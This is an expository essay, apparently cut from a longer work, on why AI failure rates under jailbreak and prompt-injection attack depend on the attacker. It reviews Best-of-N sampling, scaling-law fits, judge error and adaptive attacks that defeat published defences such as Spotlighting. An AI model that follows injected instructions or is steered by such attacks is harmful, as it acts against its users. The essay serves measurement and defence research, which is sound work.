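# Why failure rates under adversarial search are not properties of an AI model alone

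## Failures met by chance and failures found by search

A failure rate is the share of cases in which a system does something it should not. Engineers have long reported such rates for machines that break by accident, and AI developers now publish them for their models. The AI models most people use have learned from very large amounts of text and write a reply to an input, called a prompt. Most models choose each word of the reply partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness is involved. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on the first try and a harmful answer on the tenth.

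A failure may be a false statement, a damaging action, or help with something the developer has forbidden. Many failures happen to people who only want to get their work done, but others happen because someone sets out to cause them, as with jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can also take actions, such as sending email) reads, in order to make the agent act against its user.

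People who buy, regulate or insure such a system would like a signed certificate stating that it met a specified requirement in a specified test. Accidental failure rates are fairly easy to certify, but failure rates under attack are harder because they depend on who attacks, for how long and with what tools.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that each attempt to make a model fail succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before. All N attempts come to nothing with probability (1-p)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

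1-(1-p)^N.

If each request has a 0.1% chance of failure, an ordinary user meets one failure in 1,000 requests on average. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and after 5,000 tries the chance is 99.3%.

The formula also applies to an ordinary user, who has the same 63% chance of meeting at least one failure in 1,000 innocent requests. For the user, that failure is one bad answer among about 999 good ones. The attacker needs only one failure, loses little from the refusals, and can often reuse the successful input. The average failure rate per attempt is therefore a fairly good measure of the user's experience but a very poor measure of the attacker's prospects.

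All this assumes one fixed p. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (at p = 1%, 90 attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success) but warn that it may not describe attackers who adapt or requests of unequal difficulty. In practice, requests differ greatly in difficulty, which changes the shape of the curve.

In their own experiment, they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and by now old model, in plain wording with no jailbreak, so any success would come from chance alone. With one answer per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. With 100 answers per request, a second model that graded the answers counted half of the 50 requests as successes. That share is probably somewhat too high, because a grader that sees 100 answers has 100 chances to misjudge one, and some of the answers were incoherent.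 Still, a single refusal from this model was poor evidence that it would refuse the same request again.

That experiment used the same words each time, so it was not really a search. Adversarial search means deliberately trying inputs, and learning from the results, to find one that makes the system fail. The attacker's p rises as he learns, so the formula understates his chances.

### What the model settles and what it leaves open

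A model with fixed settings has some probability f(x) of failing on each possible input x. There are far too many of these probabilities to write down, but they are properties of the model and its settings, and an attacker who can only send inputs does not change them.

To combine the failure rates f(x) for individual inputs into a single rate, we have to specify how often each input occurs. If q(x) is the share of inputs that are x, the overall rate is the sum of q(x)·f(x) over all inputs. In ordinary use, the users determine q, so even there the failure rate depends on who the users are. A hospital and a games company can run the same model with the same settings and correctly record different failure rates.

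Unlike the hospital's patients, an attacker shifts his attempts toward inputs where f is high, and shifts them again when the developer repairs those failures. Under attack, q therefore depends on f and on the defences. With enough time and skill, the attacker's success rate approaches the highest f he can find, however rare that input would be among ordinary users.

Giving an attacker even a very limited choice has a visible effect. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested a filter that cleans inputs before the model reads them. The filter lowered attack success by 22% when the attacker had one template drawn at random, but by only 3% when the attacker could use whichever of 34 templates worked best on each item. The second attacker was idealised, with perfect knowledge of which template would work, but was limited to those 34, whereas a real attacker can write new ones.

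Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formalize this dependence in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals, or of attempts, judged successful in a test. They treat the ASR as an estimate of a quantity defined only once someone has specified a threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. The paper's threat model has three parts: what counts as success, which goals the attacker is likely to have, and the conditions the attacker works under. If any part changes, the ASR estimates a different quantity.

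A measured failure rate depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, with which the tested models had complied between 31% and 52% of the time without a jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and they judged one of the ten requests about political activity to be a clear violation of the developer's policy. The criterion of success matters as much as the choice of requests. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into rarely used languages, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases if success meant that the reply contained no standard phrase of refusal, and in 2.7% if a grading model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. Many of one model's replies had only translated the request back into English.

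The settings include the software around the model. The attack in *NameTrap* (2026) uses misleading variable names to lead coding agents into writing insecure code. It succeeded 75.0% of the time on the model Gemma-4-31B inside one agent program, 30.0% inside another and 11.8% inside a third. These figures call for some caution because they treat the attack as unsuccessful whenever the testers could not analyse the output. For another model in the third program, the rate was 11.0% of all output and 55.0% of the output they could analyse.

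Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes both kinds of measurement. Reflection AI, which developed the Beam model, first tested 11 models against a fixed prompt injection, a planted message that posed as the user and asked the agent to do the attacker's task first. Reflection AI used the same wording for every model and did not adjust it after a failure. Over 949 episodes per model, the attack's success rate ranged from 0.0% to 43.4%, with Beam at 3.1%. The report states that 0% means no success in these episodes, not a failure rate of zero against other attacks. The caution applies even to the same attack. If the true rate were 0.3%, 949 independent episodes would still show no success about 6% of the time, and an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

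The company then hired Gray Swan, a security firm, as a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system on behalf of those who want to know its weaknesses. Gray Swan's automated attacker had up to 200 attempts at each scenario and varied its approach. Single attempts rarely worked in any field, but the attacker found at least one working attack in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry, and in fewer than half of the scenarios in those two fields. Beam looks very safe when judged by the share of successful attempts, but less safe when judged by the share of scenarios with at least one success, even though both numbers come from the same test.

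### Malice in place of accident

The distinction is older than language models. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham asked why cryptographic protocols fail so often. Machines use these protocols to prove who they are and agree on keys, usually in only two to five messages. Anderson and Needham argued that even such short programs are hard to get right because an opponent may control the network and alter messages at will. They compared the designer's task to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called this Satan's computer and contrasted it with Murphy's, the everyday machine on which things go wrong by accident.

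In one of their cases, a large British bank stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip so that its cash machines could work while the main computers were busy at night. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine wrote another person's account number onto his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money without having to break the encryption. Wear and tear would hardly ever have turned one valid account number into another while leaving the PIN readable, so years of normal service would not have revealed the fault.

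Time in use was also a poor guide to the security of protocols that experts had read closely. One public-key protocol had a disastrous flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years. Another, which Needham co-invented, had one that went unnoticed for seventeen. No fixed p can describe flaws like these, because the probability of hitting one by accident was close to zero, while the probability of success for someone who knew the trick must have been close to one, even though the protocol had not changed.

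Schneier (2001) writes in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that engineers have to build reliable software to withstand random faults, and secure software to withstand an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to cause the worst failure at the worst time.

Anderson and Needham mainly recommended being explicit, including about the assumptions and goals from which a design starts. This matters because the same design can be sound under one set of assumptions and broken under another. The attack that took seventeen years to find works only if the victim has willingly opened a session with the attacker, who is then a participant in the system rather than just an eavesdropper. Anderson and Bond remark that a different weakness in Needham's early work was not necessarily an attack, since the inventors had claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. The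 dispute that followed was about whether a protocol should protect against outsiders or insiders, and against malicious people or merely careless ones.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a related argument about AI on different grounds. Their leading example is the phishing email, a message that lures its reader to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline with a link in it. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They make the same point about disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news and add the misleading frame himself. They conclude that safety depends on the context of use and that the main defences against misuse, such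 as email scanners, belong outside the model.

This essay covers only misuse that needs no jailbreak, and it describes jailbreaks as potentially fixable. It says its argument probably holds less strongly for failures such as prompt injection, and it allows exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. The essay shows that f in the sum above can be undefined until someone describes the setting, because the same email is a failure in one setting and a good answer in another. The argument from search is that even when failure is clearly defined, its rate still depends on the attacker. A certifier has to deal with both problems, and solving one does not solve the other.

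Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, answered that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Cullen's point is about where to put the defences. For measurement, the more serious reply is that models differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

Some models resist attack much better than others. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions.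 Two could be jailbroken for under $300 each, while testers found no general-purpose jailbreak for the other two below an estimated $14,000. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two models released six months apart and found that one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other. That comparison concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

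When the same testers use the same methods under the same conditions, a difference of that size has to come from the systems, including the safeguards around each model. Resistance to attack therefore depends partly on the model, but not on the model alone. At 0.5% per attempt, and with p fixed, about 140 attempts give an even chance of success, so the best model in the competition, though much better than the worst, was still not safe from a patient attacker. The $14,000 figure applies to the attackers FAR.AI could muster in July 2026, and it may fall when somebody publishes a better method, even if the model doesn't change. Effort is probably more useful to measure than a failure rate, but a figure for effort also has to specify the attacker.

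### Accidental fire or arson

Some AI failures occur by chance in ordinary use, while others are found by people searching for them, and the same product often has both kinds. Insurers have long faced a similar distinction between fires caused by bad wiring and fires caused by arson. Past fires are a fair guide to the risk from wiring, because wiring does not change in response to an inspection. An arsonist, however, can read the inspector's report and choose a door it does not mention. Similarly, a certifier can estimate the rate of chance failures by counting failures in a sample of ordinary requests, but that count is a poor guide to how often attackers will cause failures next year, which depends heavily on who the attackers are.

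The attacker may be a stranger. This is usually the case in prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in an email or on a web page and waits for somebody's agent to read them. He has no contract with anyone involved and may be impossible to trace, but the company that runs the agent, its customer and its insurer share an interest in keeping him out.

The attacker may be a customer, as in most jailbreaks. Customers are entitled to send prompts, so nobody can lock them out in advance, but they do have accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is far easier to spot misuse afterwards, across the hundreds of requests an account may have made, than to judge each request as it arrives, and that the prospect of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. This protection disappears when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because customers can then run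 it unmonitored.

The adversary may also be the insured party. An owner might burn down his own warehouse, and fire insurers treat him quite differently from an arsonist he has no connection to. Owners who let the sprinklers rust once the policy is signed are probably far more common. Both are examples of moral hazard, the tendency of an insured party to take less care, or to cause the loss, because insurance will pay. An AI developer can succumb to moral hazard without wanting any harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe why a developer might prefer not to find out whether its model can help hackers. If it builds the strongest possible test, it may learn that the model can, have no way to prevent it, and then have to admit to releasing the model knowingly. A developer can also tune a model to a test it knows is coming. This is the most awkward adversary for a certifier, because the applicant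 controls access to the system and supplies much of the evidence.

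## Repeated sampling: from one attempt to ten thousand

The formula 1-(1-p)^N applies to a single request whose chance of success, p, is the same on every attempt. A test of an AI model covers many requests, whose chances of success can differ by a factor of thousands. The usual measure is therefore ASR@N, the share of requests that succeed at least once within N attempts each. How fast ASR@N grows with N determines how much we can learn from a test with a hundred attempts about an attacker who makes ten thousand.

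### The Best-of-N experiment

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that much of the later work on this question starts from. The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, made small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of each, and sent the result to a model. If the model refused, they tried again with new random changes, up to 10,000 times per request. The attack requires no skill and doesn't use earlier refusals to choose the next changes. A second model, called the judge, graded the answers, and the researchers checked by hand those it flagged as harmful. They counted an answer as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information.

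Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of 159 requests (0.6%) when asked each one once in plain wording. With random changes and more attempts, ASR@N rose as follows.

| Model | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Hughes and colleagues estimate that their GPT-4o run cost about $9 in total with 100 attempts per request and $866 with 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts therefore multiplied the cost by about ten, and it raised the failure rate by 14 percentage points.

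On the strongest model from each of three developers, 500 randomly changed versions of a request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 copies of the plain one. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers more consistent, lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model, so a developer could not have stopped the attack that way alone.

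The successful prompts were unreliable. When the researchers sent one again, it produced a harmful answer about 20% of the time across text, images and audio. For text alone, the average was about 30%, ranging from 15% to 46% depending on the model. But even a prompt that works 15% of the time has a 91% chance of succeeding again within 15 more tries, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of attempts it may have taken to find.

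Developers have since replaced all of these models, and some newer systems, such as the two that FAR.AI could not jailbreak cheaply, resist attacks much better. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, a 2025 comparison of more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, reports that attack success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. It also reports that more capable models make better attackers, so the target's advantage lasts only until attackers get the next model. Defences against prompt injection have improved too. The training method in *SecPO* (2026) cut attack success on the open model Qwen3.6-27B by about a factor of ten, and the attacks that still worked took more effort. In one test suite, 140 attacks still succeeded. In 75 of those, the agent also finished the user's own task, so the user would have had little reason to notice the attack.

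Progress has been uneven, however. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of random change to the text still broke about 90% of the same 159 requests within 1,000 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The 2024 figure for the older GPT-4o-mini was 85%, though the two studies graded answers differently. The 2026 study left out the most expensive frontier models, such as GPT-5.2, for lack of budget. The most closely studied curves therefore belong to small or older models, and their mathematics applies to current models more than their specific numbers do.

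### Why the curve climbs so slowly

Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 41% of the requests within 100 attempts. If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the share with no successful attempt after 1,000 tries would be 0.59 raised to the tenth power, or about half a percent, and ASR@1000 would be 99.5%. The measured ASR@1000 was 63%.

The reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the requests and a 0.01% chance on the other half. After 100 attempts at each request, nearly all the easy ones have been broken but only about 1% of the hard ones, so ASR@100 is 50.5%. The average chance per attempt is about 5%, and putting that average into the simple formula gives 99.4%. The formula overestimates ASR whenever difficulty varies, because the chance that all N attempts fail, (1-θ)^N, is a convex function of the chance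 of success per attempt, θ. Its average across requests is therefore higher than its value at the average θ.

Hughes and colleagues saw such differences in their data. For each model, they ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took. The rankings agreed well for most pairs of models, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, and some requests were hard for nearly every model.

They also found that the curves roughly followed a power law. The negative logarithm of ASR@N, which is close to the unbroken share once most requests have been broken, shrank by about the same factor each time the number of attempts grew tenfold. This was puzzling because, for any single request, the chance that every attempt so far has failed falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the same data request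 by request and found the exponential fall that theory predicts. They then proved that the average follows a power law if the density of requests near θ = 0 is a power of θ and, under mild conditions, only if it is. There must be enough nearly impossible requests that, however many attempts the attacker has made, some are only starting to be broken.

This also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, with a success rate that rose faster than the other models'. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the attack could break every request on that model within the budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the curve.

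The same power law appears when models get many attempts at mathematics problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that this is partly because people who build test sets try to include a spread of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. If that is right, the slope depends partly on which forbidden requests HarmBench includes, and a different list would give a different slope for the same model.

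### Deriving the curve

Feng and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula with two parameters, a and b. They assume that the chance θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, which has a density proportional to θ^(a-1)·(1-θ)^(b-1) between 0 and 1. The average chance is a/(a+b), and when a is small, many requests have a chance close to zero. They also assume that attempts on the same request are independent and that θ stays the same from one attempt to the next.

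A request with chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1-θ)^N. The share of all requests still unbroken is the average of this over the distribution:

1 - ASR@N = ∫ (1-θ)^N · θ^(a-1)·(1-θ)^(b-1) / B(a, b) dθ = B(a, b+N) / B(a, b).

The integral runs from 0 to 1, and B(a, b), the Beta function, is the constant that makes the density add up to one. The integral is easy because N failures simply add N to the exponent of (1-θ), which gives another Beta function. Now B(x, y) equals Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x+y), where the Gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Substituting gives the exact result:

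1 - ASR@N = [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b+N)/Γ(a+b+N)].

For large N, Stirling's approximation reduces the second factor to N^(-a), so

1 - ASR@N ≈ [Γ(a+b)/Γ(b)] · N^(-a).

Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in their simulations. With these values, ASR at one attempt is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, and the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 10.14/6, or 1.69. At N = 100, N^(-0.4) is 0.158, so the approximation gives an unbroken share of 27% of requests, compared with 26% from the exact formula. Each further tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(-0.4), or about 0.4. The table compares the exact result with the mistaken calculation that assumes every request has the average 9.1% chance of being broken on each attempt.

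| Attempts per request | ASR@N, Beta model | Same average chance for every request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

The hard requests account for the difference. In this example, about 30% of requests have a chance of success below 1% per attempt, and about 12% have a chance below 0.1%. The average chance among requests still unsuccessful after N attempts is a/(a+b+N), which is 9.1% at the start, 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The average falls because the easier requests tend to succeed early and drop out of the group, even though each request's own chance stays the same.

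Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who picks a new request at random for every attempt and accepts any harmful answer. The simple formula still holds for this attacker if it uses the average chance, so the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1-(b/(a+b))^N. In the example, 100 such attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 99.99%. The 74% applies to an attacker who wants one particular thing. Someone who only wants to embarrass a company by extracting any forbidden answer has a much easier job.

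### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the model holds, a tester can estimate a from a small number of attempts and calculate the rest. The version that worked best also uses the success rate the tester has actually observed at the small number n:

1 - ASR@N ≈ (1 - ASR@n) · (n/N)^a.

To test it, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks against two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and had two judges grade the answers, which makes twelve combinations. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at each of the 159 requests, enough to measure ASR@1000 accurately. They then forecast ASR@1000 using only 100 randomly chosen attempts per request. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The paper's abstract gives the same figure, but its introduction gives 1.25.

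The comparison method, which estimates each request's chance of success separately and applies the simple formula to it, was off by 12.04 points. If a request never succeeded in 100 attempts, this method sets its chance to exactly zero and so predicts that no further attempt will succeed. The Beta model avoids this by using the other requests to estimate how many of the apparent zeros are probably just small chances.

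The new method's largest error was 6 points, for the random-text attack on GPT-4.1-mini under one of the judges, where it forecast 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution fitted this combination only marginally in a statistical check. Nine of the twelve combinations passed the check and two clearly failed it, but the forecasts for those two were within 2.3 points. The method seems to stay accurate when the distribution is somewhat wrong, at least when forecasting over one factor of ten.

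Testing with a single attempt can even rank attacks in the wrong order. One of the three attacks, ADV-LLM, uses a model trained to write adversarial text. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, it succeeded on roughly 27% of requests, compared with 15% for random changes to the text, according to the fitted curves. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken it, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted a was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. A larger a means that success grows faster with more attempts (one sentence in the paper has this backwards, but its formulas are right). ADV-LLM works very well on some requests but almost never on others, while random changes have a small chance of working on nearly every request.

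These parameters depend on more than the target model. For the random changes, one judge's verdicts gave a = 0.37 on GPT-4.1-mini and 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, while the other judge's verdicts on the same attacks gave 0.31 and 0.54. Feng and colleagues warn that the numbers describe the chosen requests under one combination of attacker, target and judge, and that changing the requests may change every forecast. A certificate that gave a value of a for a model without specifying the requests, attacker and judge would be meaningless.

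The Beta model also implies that every request breaks eventually, which may be false, since a filter might block some requests every time. Feng and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a share π of requests has exactly zero chance of success, so that ASR@N levels off at 1-π. But π is hard to measure because testing cannot distinguish an impossible request from a very hard one. Even if 10,000 attempts on a request all fail, its chance of success per attempt could still be 0.03%.

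### The dispute over the curve's shape

A power law has a fixed exponent, but Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the real exponent drifts upward as attempts accumulate. In this account, each request has a barrier of height E, and the average chance of success per attempt is e^(-E). If the heights are roughly normally distributed, the chances are roughly log-normal, with fewer nearly impossible requests than under a Beta distribution. Very hard requests then thin out faster than the power law implies, so the attacker does better at large N.

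Biroli tested this with 400 harmful requests on modest-sized open models, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The Beta model also allows some rise at small N, because its power law holds only for large N, but it predicts that the exponent then levels off at a. Fitted on at most 100 variations of each request, the new law predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two models. The Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

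That is a real improvement, although the new law has five parameters and the Beta model has only two. It matters little in practice for the smaller of the two models, where the laws disagree only after both put ASR@N above 99.9%. It matters more for the larger model, where they diverge within a few hundred attempts.

The earlier forecasts give Biroli some indirect support. If the exponent rises, a forecast that keeps it fixed should underestimate the attacker's success rate. Feng and colleagues report that their remaining errors lean towards underestimation. Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 text attempts to forecast the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 points, and consistently underestimated it for models with a high final success rate. Neither result proves that the distribution is log-normal, but anyone using these curves should expect them to underestimate attack success.

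Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a different departure from the power law. The unbroken share followed a power law when requests were simply repeated, but when a strong attack added specially constructed text to requests sent to a weak model, it also picked up an exponential factor e^(-μN), which eventually dominates. Their explanation is that a strong attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful answer, so no group of nearly impossible requests remains. The small Llama-3.2-3B showed this effect, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law under attack.

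Biroli suspects that the exponential fall comes from testing too few requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, which alone determines the curve once attacks have succeeded on the others. The chance that a single request is still resisting falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so the whole curve does too. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential fall began later in the larger subsets, which would not happen if it were a property of the model. This shows that the limited number of requests caused the exponential fall in Biroli's own data. Halder and colleagues used other attacks, and a strong enough attack could well remove the hard requests as they describe, so each explanation may be correct for its own experiments.

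*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports a third shape. It plots success against the attacker's compute, measured in arithmetic operations, for four families of attack, and fits a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. The different horizontal axis makes this curve hard to compare directly with ASR@N, but it clearly gives a different forecast for an attacker with a great deal of compute: it allows for goals that more compute will not reach, while the power law implies that the attacker will eventually reach all of them. The candidate curves can look much alike over the range people have tested and differ most beyond it, where someone worried about a determined attacker would need a forecast.

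### Repeating the measurement

All these curves are calculated as if the judge's verdict were a fact. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who work at the chip company Qualcomm, argue that the ASR is a random variable, and that the ASR a paper reports from a single run depends on chance in that run. They ran four attacks on five open models and varied the sources of chance one at a time.

Measured success rates depended heavily on the judge, a language model that can grade the same answer differently each time. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when an attack prompt counted as successful only if the judge returned ten verdicts of "harmful" out of ten, instead of one out of one. With the judge's temperature at zero, the extra verdicts made no difference. At a temperature of 1.0, the ten-verdict success rate for one attack was 32%, compared with 86% at zero. Changing only the attack's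 random seed usually moved the result by up to 20 points, and in one configuration by 50.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the evaluation set had only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. With ten prompts and a true rate of 70%, the standard error from chance is about 14 points. Under the definition that Feng and colleagues use, ASR@N is a fixed number because it averages over all the randomness, but any measurement of it is an estimate and needs an error margin.

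Monteuuis and colleagues recommend counting only prompts that succeed consistently. This makes sense for removing the judge's mistakes and for comparing attacks, but it would be the wrong measure of risk from an attacker who needs a single harmful answer, because a prompt that works once in ten tries is enough for him. Consistency matters much more to someone who wants to sell a working jailbreak.

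A judge can also be consistently wrong. Biroli had people check 500 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. They found that only 14% of the answers one judge had flagged as harmful were harmful, compared with 79% for the other judge. The fitted curve forecast both judges' flags well, so an accurate forecast is not evidence that the flagged answers are harmful. Repeated sampling produces more of these false alarms.

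### What an insurer could use

An insurer pricing a policy that pays when a particular model gives harmful help could use a fitted curve for some of the work. The curve can indicate how much an attacker gains by trying ten times as often, or how many attempts a given success rate requires. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues estimated that random changes would break 95% of the requests on Llama-3.1-8B after 466 attempts each, and the true number was 484. In two other cases, they estimated 382 when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223. These estimates are accurate enough to show whether a new safeguard has made a known attack ten times harder or has made almost no difference.

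The insurer would also need to know N, which no test of the model can measure. Feng and colleagues extend their formula to a stream of prompts in which only a share h is harmful and the attacker pursues a single goal. N·h then replaces N. The share h depends on how many people attack the system and how persistent they are. It also depends on the company, which can close an account after its fiftieth refused request and so keep N small for anyone who cannot easily open another.

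Extrapolation is better justified for failures in ordinary use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small test set to estimate how often rare failures will occur once a model handles far more queries than anyone could test. Its forecasts account for growth in the number of queries but not for changes in the kind of query, and the paper expresses the hope that for many risks, past queries will resemble future ones. That hope is reasonable for customers asking about their holiday bookings, but attackers have every reason to send queries unlike past ones.

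Each curve in this section is for a fixed attack method. Biroli states that the barrier model does not describe attacks that improve step by step, and Feng and colleagues note that their three attacks are not necessarily the most advanced available. The forecast is therefore closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. As long as the model and its safeguards stay the same, an attacker can always match the tested method's results by using it, and may do much better with another.

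The original experiment already contained evidence of how much better an attack can get. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a second known technique, they needed 218 attempts per request on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match what had previously taken 6,000. They also attacked Cygnet, a model Gray Swan built to resist jailbreaks. Random changes alone broke 5% of the requests. After the researchers added their own instruction to the set-up, the same attack with up to 6,000 attempts per request broke 67%. An insurer who extrapolated from the 5% would have been using the curve for the weaker attack.

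## Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

The curves for repeated sampling describe an attacker who sticks to one method. An attacker can also study a new defence and change the attack. Security researchers call an attack adaptive if it is designed or adjusted against a particular defence. A static test sends every system the same list of attack texts, usually ones that worked on earlier models. Static tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, and many developers of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have relied on them.

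In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, using the methods they expected to work best against each one. Previously reported attack success against most of these defences had been near zero. One kind of automated attack follows mathematical signals from inside the model, another trains a second model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and a third has a language model keep rewriting the most promising texts found so far. All three repeatedly propose a text, send it to the defended system, score the result, and use the score to propose a better text. The researchers also held an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 people did much the same by hand.

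Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve defences. PIGuard, a filter designed to detect injected instructions, was more effective than most, but the automated search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios when the filter protected Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two defences against prompt injection

Spotlighting, one of the twelve, marks which parts of the input are trusted and tells the model to concentrate on those. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model focused on it. Nasr and colleagues tested both on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in which an agent reads emails, calendars and messages that may contain planted instructions. They report that AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

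The results differ between the models behind the defences. Each cell gives the share of scenarios in which the fixed attack succeeded, followed by the share in which the search succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
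| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model with no added defence, so its training accounts for most of the resistance. Under search, neither the training nor the added defences made much difference. GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the "above 95%" summary. The fixed attack never worked on it, and Spotlighting seems to have given it some protection against the search. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

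The two figures in each cell also come from attacks with different numbers of tries. The fixed attack used one template, while the search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario, and a scenario counted as broken if any text worked. The search rarely needed that many queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, half of the successful searches took no more than 14 queries, compared with 13 when the model had no defence.

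### How 1% and 99% can both be correct

The two rates belong to different threat models, so in the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues they estimate different quantities. The 1% estimates how often a well-known attack text works against Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, while the 99% estimates what share of the same scenarios a well-equipped specialist can break within 800 tries. Both can be accurate. A company should care about the 1% if it expects people to copy old attacks from the internet, and about the 99% if it expects a specialist.

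Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). One published comparison fails the first condition. It reported 89% success for one jailbreak method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival, but the first method drew 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the rival got a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 98%. The first method might still be better, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

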